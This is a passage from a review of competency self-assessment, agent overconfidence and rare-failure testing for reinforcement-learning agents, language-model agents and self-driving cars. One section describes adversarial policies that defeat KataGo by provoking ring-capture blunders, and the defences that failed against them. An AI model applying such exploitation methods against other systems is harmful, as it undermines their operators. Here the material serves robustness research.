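The score runs from −1 to 1, but it is not a probability. Suppose a drone has to visit at least three targets, and it visits exactly three in 60% of the simulations. If it visits two in the other 40%, U is 0.6, L is 0.4 and GOA is 0.2. If it visits none in the other 40%, L is 1.2 and GOA is −0.33. The chance of success is 60% in both cases. Penalising large failures more heavily can be sensible, but the label for −0.33 is "bad", which is supposed to mean a high chance of failure. A user who wants a probability needs the share of simulations that reached the threshold.

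*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) applied GOA to a simulated aircraft that had one minute to visit up to six targets. The aircraft planned its actions with a world model learned from 40,000 flights with random controls. In 25 simulations without wind, it always visited three targets and had 52% of its battery left on average. In another 25 with a 7 metre per second wind, it visited 2.5 targets on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and had 27% of its battery left. For a threshold of three targets, GOA was 1 without wind and near 0 with it.

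Conlon and colleagues did not compare these forecasts with a separate set of flights, so the experiment shows that GOA responds to wind but not that it is accurate. Even 25 successes in 25 simulations leave the success rate somewhat uncertain, since the lower limit of its Wilson interval is 87%.

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, compared forecasts with results, using 1,000 forecasts for each of two tasks. In one task, a robot arm pushed a ball to a target. The best calibrated of the three world models they tried generates varied possible futures and keeps a memory of earlier steps. It had a Brier score of 0.088 on this task, but that score is hard to judge without the arm's success rate. If the arm succeeded 90% of the time, always forecasting 90% would score 0.09.

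The other task was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. When random disturbances affected the cart, the best model had a Brier score of 0.175, while a model that predicts only one future scored 0.485. Such a model can forecast only 0% or 100%, so its score is the share of its forecasts that were wrong. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25.

### Updating the forecast during the task

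A forecast can become outdated when the environment changes, but repeating all the simulations at every step takes too long. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) proposes repeating them only after a surprise. At each step, the agent compares what it observes with what its world model predicted, using the surprise index, which is the total probability of all observations less likely than the actual one.

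Suppose the model gives an 80% chance of seeing no craters, 12% of seeing one, 6% of seeing two and 2% of seeing three. If the agent sees one crater, the index is 0.08. If it sees two, the index is 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so the agent runs new simulations from its current position. Even if the model is correct, the agent will see two or three craters 8% of the time and run new simulations unnecessarily, but this only wastes computing time.

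Conlon and colleagues simulated a robot that chose one of three delivery points on a grid, where craters could disable it and dust made its movements unreliable. They compared choosing at random, choosing by GOA at the start, and choosing again by GOA after each surprise, with 100 attempts per method in each environment. When the obstacles stayed in place, the two GOA methods did equally well and both beat random choice. When the obstacles moved after ten steps, the robot made significantly more deliveries by reassessing than by the other two methods. The published test statistic implies that the choice of method accounted for about 23% of the variation in deliveries.

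*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes a later version that included a physical robot. On average, a surprise check took 0.003 seconds and a new set of ten simulations took 46 seconds. In simulated runs with seven trigger thresholds, more sensitive triggers used more computing time but produced assessments closer to a GOA recalculated at every step, which was the study's measure of accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that occasional reassessment can approximate constant reassessment, but it doesn't test whether either matches how often the robot actually arrived.

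In tests on the physical robot, with 20 runs per condition, the surprise check reacted as intended to unexpected sandbags and a box in the robot's path. In ten further demonstrations, the robot stopped at a box and reported "very bad confidence". After a supervisor steered it around the box, it reported "very good confidence" and finished the task. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations show that the system works but not that it would help an ordinary operator.

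### Do such reports help people?

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes an online study in which 155 people guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. Participants could drive it themselves, let it drive, or abort. On some tasks they first saw a report such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". For some participants the report came from 100 simulations of the task, and for others it was random.

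Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. The effect was modest, at about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 (the paper gives 0.22, which does not match its test statistic). Participants also aborted more often when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures may have become aborted tasks instead of successes. Their stated trust in the robot hardly changed. A second online study, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), found improvements in performance, trust, and the choice of when to let the robot drive.

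In the first study, participants tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. A wrong report can therefore lead people to let the robot drive where it will fail.

### When forecast and policy are wrong together

A learned world model is usually trained on the same experience as the policy, so both can be wrong in the same unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a robot has trained only on dry floors. Its policy brakes one metre before an obstacle, and its world model predicts that it will stop in time. On a wet floor, all its simulations still end safely, so the robot forecasts success with near certainty and then slides into the obstacle. Running more simulations would only repeat the error. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their world model accounts for chance in the environment but not for its own lack of training data.

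Using the same world model to plan and to predict success adds a bias towards optimism. Suppose two routes each have a true success rate of 70%, and the model independently estimates each at either 60% or 80%, with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but the agent chooses the route with the higher estimate. The higher estimate is 80% three times out of four, so the average forecast for the chosen route is 75%.

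The delivery experiment did not test for shared errors. The policy had trained without any obstacles, but the world model copied the environment, including every known obstacle, so the forecasts used information that the policy lacked. Markers on the obstacles also helped the physical robot identify them with its camera. On the wet floor, a surprise check would detect the problem only once the robot began to slide, and new simulations would still assume a dry floor unless something corrected the model.

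One precaution is to check whether the situation is familiar before trusting the forecast. Disagreement among several models can indicate that it is unfamiliar, and IxDRL bases its familiarity signal on this disagreement. The robot in *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) asks a person about its competence when it does not recognise its surroundings, then applies the answer to similar places, such as other corridors. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second forecast of whether the first is correct. That second forecast would also need evidence from unfamiliar conditions to be reliable in them.

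### Forecasts by language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can simply state a probability when asked. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 software engineering tasks. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy, which could read the code but not run it, forecast whether the attempt would succeed. The models, all since replaced by newer ones, were far too optimistic:

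| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after seeing the solution | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Same, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after seeing the solution | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Best Brier score of the three forecasts | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
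| Brier score of always forecasting the actual rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Predicting a model's average success rate for every task would have earned a better Brier score than the model's own forecasts. Seeing the finished solution did not improve the model's ability to distinguish success from failure, and may have reduced it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the model's confidence, but with 100 tasks none of the differences in AUROC is statistically significant.

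Claude's forecasts during the attempt show that good calibration can be misleading. Its average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters. The later averages were closest to the true success rate of 27%, but forecasts fell about as much for successful attempts as for failures, and the AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

Rescaling GPT's forecasts after the fact reduced their expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. This kind of rescaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination. Because GPT's AUROC was only 0.58, most of the rescaled forecasts must be close to 35%. Telling GPT to look for bugs also lowered its forecasts about equally for successes and failures. The same instruction lowered Claude's forecasts by 16 points for failures and 8 for successes, which would be a gain in discrimination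 if it holds up in a larger test.

Other studies also find overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average forecast was too high by 13 points for GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder benchmark, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models' forecasts fell by less than their success rates.

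Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this. An earlier version, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, reported that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a task, unlike those in the software engineering test. After experiencing failure, most models became only slightly less overconfident.

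### Training an agent to forecast

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used reinforcement learning to improve the forecasts of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model stated its chance of success, c, at every step, and earned a reward based on the Brier score once the result Y (1 for success, 0 for failure) was known:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is p and the model states c, its average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². This is highest when c equals p, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. With a true chance of 30%, for example, stating 30% gives an average reward of 0.79, and stating 90% gives 0.43.

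In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, training reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. Discrimination in the first three steps improved less. The AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward, compared with 0.02 in a control that rewarded only the correct format. Hathidara trained each version with a single seed, so some of the differences between rewards may be due to chance.

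In a separate experiment with recorded episodes from three environments, training raised the forecasts' AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. These figures include steps from every stage of an episode, which makes forecasting easier. If failed episodes run longer, for instance, a late step is more likely to belong to a failure. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached 0.79–0.86 and beat the trained forecasts in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the influence of these two factors, the trained forecasts still had an AUROC of 0.63–0.81, while the untrained ones were near chance.

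Hathidara also separated two skills that a single AUROC combines: recognising which tasks the agent will fail and which attempts at the same task will fail. The trained agent improved mainly at the first skill, which it could use from its first step. An outside evaluator can often predict which tasks the agent will fail too, using the task's demands and the agent's past results. The agent found it harder to learn to tell a good attempt from a bad one, which a supervisor would need to step in at the right moment.

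## How are rare failures found and their rate estimated?

When an agent fails only once in 100,000 episodes, an ordinary test will probably contain no failures, so the evaluator learns neither what makes the agent fail nor how often it does. Researchers therefore test the agent in situations where they think failures are more likely. This makes failures much easier to find, but the agent fails far more often in the test than it would in use, so estimating its true failure rate requires a correction.

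### What a test without failures can rule out

Suppose a delivery robot completes n independent episodes without a failure. If its failure probability is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about

3/n

After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. The robot may be far more reliable than that, but 1,000 episodes are too few to show it. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million episodes without a failure. The bound holds only if the test follows the operational profile, with each kind of scenario as common as in actual use.

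*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car maker that thinks one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it has fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. By the formula above, the maker would need 300 million test miles without an accident to be 95% confident of this.

A test can also miss a failure that it is long enough to expect. With 1/p episodes, the agent fails once on average, but the chance of seeing no failure is still 37%. With 2/p episodes, it is 13.5%. (Uesato and colleagues put this second figure above 50%, which is a mistake.)

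Their own experiments included simulated humanoids that started in various poses and had to stand without falling. They trained five such agents, and the median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 1,000 random episodes would miss this weakness 99% of the time. Even a test of 300,000 episodes, more than the agent was trained on, would miss it 6.5% of the time.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

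A neural network could learn to predict which starting poses make the humanoid fall, but it would need many examples of falls, and the finished agent provides almost none. Uesato and colleagues solved this problem by using the agent's own training history, when it was weaker and fell more often:

1. During training, record the starting conditions and outcome of each episode, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the algorithm was adding to the agent's actions.
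2. Train a failure predictor on these records, leaving out the earliest part of training, when the agent failed constantly.
3. Draw many random starting conditions and predict how likely the finished agent is to fail from each.
4. Run the agent from the one with the highest prediction, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until it fails.

They compared this with random testing, and with a simpler method that reruns the starting conditions of failures from training. In a second task, an agent drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. The table gives the expected number of episodes before the first failure, as the median and range over five agents:

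| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Rerunning failures from training | No better than random | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |

For the humanoid, the predictor chose each starting pose from 10,000 candidates, so 33 episodes involved about 330,000 predictions. Predictions take little computation compared with running the simulator. Finding a failure took 77 hours on average with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train it. The saving would be larger on a physical robot, where every episode takes up equipment and staff time.

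### From guided tests to a failure rate

The median humanoid agent failed about once in 33 guided episodes, or 3% of the time, but this says nothing about how often it fails from ordinary starting poses. To estimate that, an evaluator can use importance sampling, which gives each result the weight

weight = probability of the scenario in actual use / probability of the scenario in the test

and averages the weighted failures over all the episodes.

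Suppose hard scenarios make up 1% of a robot's work, and the robot fails in 10% of them but never in easy ones. Its true failure rate is then 0.1%. An evaluator runs 1,000 episodes, half of them hard, and sees about 50 failures, a raw rate of 5%. To correct for the extra hard episodes, the evaluator weights each one by the hard scenarios' share of the work divided by their share of the test, which is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The 50 failures then count as one failure in 1,000 episodes, which matches the true rate of 0.1%.

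In 1,000 random episodes, the evaluator would expect one failure but would have a 37% chance of seeing none. The standard error of the estimated failure rate is 0.1 percentage points with random testing and 0.014 with the weighted test, so random testing would need about 50 times as many episodes to be equally precise.

This advantage disappears if the evaluator is wrong about where the robot fails. Suppose the robot also fails in 0.1% of easy scenarios, which raises its true failure rate to about 0.2%. There is then a 61% chance that none of the 500 easy episodes fails, which would put the estimate around 0.1%, half the true rate. If one easy episode does fail, its weight of 1.98 adds about 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. The weighted estimate is still right on average, but it is no more precise than an estimate from random testing with the same number of episodes.

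Uesato and colleagues prove that an estimate varies least if the test picks each scenario with a probability proportional to

(its probability in actual use) × √(its failure probability)

In the example with failures in easy scenarios, hard scenarios should therefore make up about 9% of the test, not half. An evaluator who only wants to see one failure should instead run the most dangerous scenario repeatedly. Estimating a rate requires covering every kind of scenario in which the agent might fail, so guidance helps less with this than with finding one failure.

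Uesato and colleagues counted how many episodes each method needed for a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three. For the humanoid, random testing needed 510,000 episodes and the failure predictor needed 15,000. This is a 34-fold improvement, compared with more than 3,000-fold for finding a first failure. For driving, random testing needed 11,000 episodes and the failure predictor needed 750.

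The weighted estimates also helped to choose between agents. Of 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved during training, 36 never failed under random testing, so random testing could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the guided test was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would also have been a poor choice.

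### Do old and new agents fail in related ways?

The method assumes, as Uesato and colleagues state, that the weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. The predictor must identify which scenarios are more dangerous than others, but its predictions need not match how often the finished agent fails, because multiplying them all by the same number would change neither the search nor the weighted estimate. Suppose a delivery robot drops parcels on stairs early in training, then masters stairs but still walks into glass doors. If the early versions rarely reached a glass door, an evaluator using a predictor trained on their failures would keep testing the robot on stairs.

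The results on the two tasks give the assumption some support, because the predictor's estimates were not erratic. They would have been, as in the example with easy scenarios, if the predictor had missed a common type of failure. But one humanoid agent still fell from some poses after it had stopped falling from all those that had made it fall in training, so an agent can stop repeating every recorded failure and still be unsafe.

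As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside the guided one and using the random test's estimate if it finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it does not help when failures are too rare for the random test to find.

### Starting from what makes the task hard

People often know which scenarios should be hard, and this knowledge can replace a learned predictor. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) ask the tester to name the most difficult value of each condition. In CartPole, for example, the pole is hardest to balance when the cart starts far from the centre and moving fast. Their method, prior random testing (PRT), tries these values first and places each new test far from the previous ones, so it also explores the rest of the range in case the tester is wrong.

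They compared PRT with random testing and four older methods on agents that had failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and QD use the agent's rewards to decide where to look next, and G-Model generates tests with a neural network. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions:

| Method | CartPole | Lunar Lander | MountainCar | Humanoid |
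|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

In CartPole and Lunar Lander, random testing needed fewer tests than all four older methods, though in Lunar Lander its advantage over the three reward-guided methods is small enough to be chance. The reward can't guide the search in CartPole because every successful episode earns exactly 500 points, whether the agent was nearly perfect or almost dropped the pole. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad, some safe landings earn low rewards, which draws the search away from failures.

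PRT's advantage for the humanoid is also uncertain. That agent failed in 112 of 100,000 random tests, so random testing should take about 893 tests on average to find a failure. The 1,261 in the table was therefore partly bad luck. Compared with 893, PRT saves 41% of the tests instead of 58%.

In MountainCar, MDPFuzz benefits from the low rewards that surround the failures and from PRT's slightly wrong estimate of the hardest starting point. The count behind its apparent easy win excludes 2,000 successful random tests that it was given to learn from. At this agent's failure rate, 2,000 random tests would have about a two in three chance of including at least one failure.

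### Predicting failures by imagining the episode

Most recent methods follow Uesato and colleagues in learning a surrogate model, which predicts the agent's result without running the agent and takes little compute. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, INDAGO, which Biagiola and Tonella published in 2024. INDAGO trains a small neural network on the scenarios and outcomes in the training log, then searches for the scenario with the highest predicted chance of failure. One version uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the most promising scenarios and keeps the best results. Another uses hill climbing, which adjusts one scenario step by step. Both versions start from failures in the log.

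INDAGO's network goes directly from a scenario to a prediction of success or failure. Xu and colleagues' system, DreamTest, instead learns a world model from every step in the log, including how the agent tends to act. It simulates several episodes for each scenario and gives each one the score

score = Σ P(episode ends at step t) × P(failure, if it ends there)

Suppose an imagined parking attempt has a 20% chance of ending at a wall, where the predicted failure probability is 0.9, and an 80% chance of ending in the parking space, where it is 0.05. The score is (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.22. DreamTest averages the scores of the imagined episodes and uses the result only to rank scenarios. It trains on a deliberately high share of failures, so the scores are not true probabilities.

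Xu and colleagues tested it on three agents: one that parks a car, one that keeps a humanoid upright, and one that drives a small car called DonkeyCar by camera. Each method proposed 50 scenarios, which they then ran in the simulator. They counted only novel failures, meaning those whose scenario did not match a failure already in the log. For each task, the table shows the average for the best search algorithm with each kind of surrogate, using ten models together:

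| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best older surrogate | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Difference | 29% | 22% | 79% |

The difference for the humanoid is not statistically significant. When the search used the genetic algorithm, INDAGO's network found more novel failures than DreamTest on parking (11.2 against 10.1) and on DonkeyCar (5.5 against 3.8).

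Imagining the episode helped most where the outcome depends on a long interaction with the surroundings. Xu and colleagues used the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) to measure how well the surrogates ranked scenarios. AUPRC is higher when real failures are near the top of the list. Without imagined episodes, DreamTest's AUPRC fell from 0.393 to 0.177 on DonkeyCar but only from 0.210 to 0.205 on the humanoid. Whether the humanoid falls depends mostly on its starting pose, which the model already has.

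### Outdated labels and replayed failures

Xu and colleagues also found two faults in how earlier studies had tested surrogates. The first is that the training log records how the agent performed during training, which can differ from how the finished agent would perform. When they reran the logged scenarios with the finished agent, the result changed in 2% of parking, 8% of humanoid and 10% of DonkeyCar scenarios.

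These percentages understate the problem because most of the logged scenarios were successes. In parking, 71 of about 118 recorded failures turned into successes, so 60% of the failure labels were out of date. The share was about 59% for the humanoid and 38% for DonkeyCar. Nearly as many humanoid scenarios changed from success to failure as from failure to success, so learning is not the only cause. Chance within episodes probably explains many of those changes.

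DreamTest nevertheless ranked scenarios almost as accurately when measured against the new labels as against the old ones. On parking, for example, its AUROC fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. This supports the assumption that old and new agents fail in related ways. Although the individual failures in the log are unreliable, the kinds of scenario that cause failures change less.

The second fault is that a search that starts from known failures can return those same failures. When DreamTest used the genetic algorithm on DonkeyCar, its 50 proposals produced an average of 36.8 failures, but 33 of these were exact copies of failures in the log and only 3.8 were new. Counting all failures would have made this the best DonkeyCar result in the study's main comparison. When DreamTest instead ranked 3,000 fresh random tracks and proposed the 50 most dangerous, it found 12.2 new failures.

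A failure can count as novel and still be nearly identical to a known one, because the rule excludes only scenarios that match to four decimal places. Xu and colleagues therefore also grouped failures by how the agent behaved, for example by the path of the car. They repeated this with every number of groups from 2 to 40, so that the result would not depend on one choice. DreamTest generally covered the most groups. On DonkeyCar, its failures fell into an average of 4.8 groups when it used ranking but only 1.1 when it used the genetic algorithm, which kept finding the same crash. Failures in different groups may still share a cause, such as a steering policy that reacts too late in every kind of bend.

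On DonkeyCar, the finished agent failed on 12.8% of the logged tracks. At that rate, 50 random tracks would produce about six failures, but random testing found fewer than one on average. The logged tracks are probably harder than the random ones, in which case a failure rate estimated from the log would be much higher than the agent's ordinary rate.

### A weak opponent that beats a superhuman player

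In a game, an evaluator can search for failures by training an opponent to cause them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) did this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues froze a copy of it and trained an adversary solely to beat that copy. The adversary could make only legal moves, but when planning them it could query KataGo's network to predict the replies.

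The first adversary exploited a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning that KataGo did not look ahead before choosing a move. Wang and colleagues then forbade such passes and trained a second adversary, which lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99%, and that estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

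The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, a measure of how many possible continuations the program examines per move. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo lost less often with more search, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

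The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it does not win by playing Go well. Its strategy is also simple enough for people to use. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned it from the game records and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

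### Can training remove the weakness?

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games in positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again and tried two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. Each defended program then faced new or further trained adversaries:

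| Defence | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Visits of the defended program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | New "gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary, trained for longer | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
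| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

None of the defences withstood the new adversaries. All the attacks except the gift attack used rings. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recovering. The vision transformer also failed, so the old network design is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that always faces an opponent that plays the same way it does may never explore the positions it misjudges.

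The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks and sometimes made the attacks less effective. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Programs also needed fairly little compute to learn to beat any fixed adversary, so training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might work. The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to later versions.

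### What a provoked failure says about competence

KataGo's competence depends on its opponent, which is one of the conditions c in C(π, c). Its success probability is close to 1 against the best human players using ordinary strategies, but was about 0.03 against the 2023 adversary. An average over ordinary games would hardly reflect this weakness, because ordinary players rarely build such rings.

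The failure also shows that KataGo's way of judging whether stones are safe works for the shapes that come up in normal play but not for rings. KataGo misjudged a ring of stones in danger even with enormous amounts of search, although an amateur can see the danger. This weakness is similar to the Pong agents' reliance on the opposing paddle.

A provoked failure matters more when somebody has a reason to provoke it. Nobody arranges office furniture to make a delivery robot fall over, so the robot's owner can reasonably care most about how often such an arrangement occurs by accident. Game-playing programs and systems that screen payments for fraud have opponents who look for weaknesses and repeat whatever works. After the ring attack became public, other people used it to beat several Go programs. This changed the chance of meeting a ring, so a failure rate estimated from earlier games was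 out of date.

In game theory, an agent's exploitability is how much better the best possible opponent does against it than against perfect play. Nobody can calculate this for Go, and a trained adversary gives only a lower bound, because a better one may exist. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained adversaries against Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker. Those trained against an early version earned about 1.0 units per round, while those trained against later versions earned about 0.25. Solly had evidently become harder for that learning algorithm to exploit, but a stronger algorithm might win more.

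MADRID, a method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches for game situations in which an agent does badly, without training an adversary.

### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

On the parking task, DreamTest found 14.5 novel failures in 50 tests, or 29%, although the agent failed in only 1.4% of the logged scenarios. The 29% measures how well the search works on this agent. A better search would find more failures in the same agent, and finding none may mean only that the search was poor. KataGo's developers could have reported zero losses to the original adversary shortly before a new adversary won nearly half its games.

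Ranking agents by the number of failures found can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose a search finds 12 failures of robot A and 3 of robot B. If A's failures all involve a type of lift that it uses once a year, and B's involve wet ramps that it crosses every day, B will fail far more often in use.

Importance weights can correct a failure count only if the evaluator knows how likely the test was to select each scenario. Uesato and colleagues could calculate this probability because they drew scenarios at random and accepted each one with a known probability. Genetic algorithms and hill climbing don't provide it, since each new scenario depends on the results of previous ones. A trained Go adversary creates positions that may have practically no chance of occurring in ordinary games, so their weight would be close to zero.

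An evaluator can still use a search to decide where to measure. Suppose the search shows that a robot has trouble with wet ramps, which occur in 2% of its deliveries. The evaluator runs 200 randomly chosen deliveries with wet ramps, and the robot fails in 60, or 30%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 24% to 37%. Wet ramps therefore cause failures in about 0.5% to 0.7% of all deliveries. The evaluator then runs 3,000 random deliveries without wet ramps and sees no failures, so by the 3/n rule, other causes add at most about 0.1 percentage points. The robot's overall failure rate is therefore probably between 0.5% and 0.8%, and most of its failures involve wet ramps.

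## What can a finite set of scenarios not show?

The robot's failure rate on wet ramps combined two kinds of delivery. A self-driving car meets far more kinds of situation than the robot does and can kill people in some of them, so researchers in automated driving have studied most closely what a set of test scenarios can show. Most of the systems discussed below are not reinforcement learning agents, but the arguments concern how a system is tested, not how it was trained, so they apply equally to a learned policy.

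### From a description to a test

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, describe scenarios at three levels of detail. The table uses their example of a car behind a truck, with invented numbers:

| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | A description in words | A car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve |
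| Logical scenario | A range for each parameter, sometimes with probabilities | Curve radius 600 to 900 metres, truck 20 to 100 metres ahead |
| Concrete scenario | One value for each parameter | Curve radius 750 metres, truck 45 metres ahead |

Testers can run only concrete scenarios, and they must also specify what the car should do. A single logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones because its parameter ranges are continuous.

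The word "concrete" has caused some confusion when applied to scenarios. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix every vehicle's whole path from those that fix only certain attributes, such as the starting distance. A scenario of the second kind can unfold differently each time it is run, so an agent that passes it once may fail it the next time.

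### One set of results, two risks

To combine the results, a tester needs to know the exposure of each scenario type, meaning its share of all the scenarios the car will meet. The exposures together make up the operational profile. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give the overall failure probability in a random scenario as

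overall failure probability = Σ (exposure of type i) × (failure probability in type i)

Suppose a car has the failure probabilities below, and a company wants to use it either in a suburb by day or in a city centre at night:

| Scenario type | Failure probability | Exposure, suburb by day | Exposure, city at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 0.01% | 95% | 70% |
| Turning left across traffic | 0.2% | 4.9% | 20% |
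| Pedestrian steps out between parked cars | 3% | 0.1% | 10% |
| **Overall** | | **0.022%** | **0.347%** |

The car's test results are the same in both places, but it fails about once in 4,500 scenarios in the suburb and once in 290 in the city, which makes the risk almost 16 times as high in the city. Pedestrians account for about an eighth of the failures in the suburb and 86% in the city, so the company would also have different reasons to improve the car.

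Each failure probability in the table is an average over many concrete scenarios. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) therefore requires an exposure for each functional scenario and a realistic distribution over its concrete scenarios. If testers deliberately choose pedestrians who step out very close to the car, they have to correct the result with importance weights before using it in the sum.

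Failures also differ in severity. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies exposure, crash probability and crash consequences. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a longer chain, from the scenario to a dangerous behaviour, a collision and an injury. For example, a scenario might occur once in ten hours, and the car might brake too late in 1% of cases. If 20% of these cases led to a collision and 30% of the collisions injured somebody, the car would cause an injury about once in 17,000 hours.

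### Why test scenarios at all?

Human drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles. By the 3/n bound, a self-driving car would have to drive a million miles without a crash to show that it is no worse, and much farther for rarer events such as deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating reliability by road mileage alone was impractical. According to *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026), scenario-based testing has since become the dominant response to this problem.

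Scenario tests can stage dangerous situations. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a robotic platform to move a dummy child across the path of a Tesla running the company's Full Self-Driving software. The Tesla avoided a collision in all five variations. No tester could arrange this with a real child, and a car on ordinary roads might go for years without encountering this situation.

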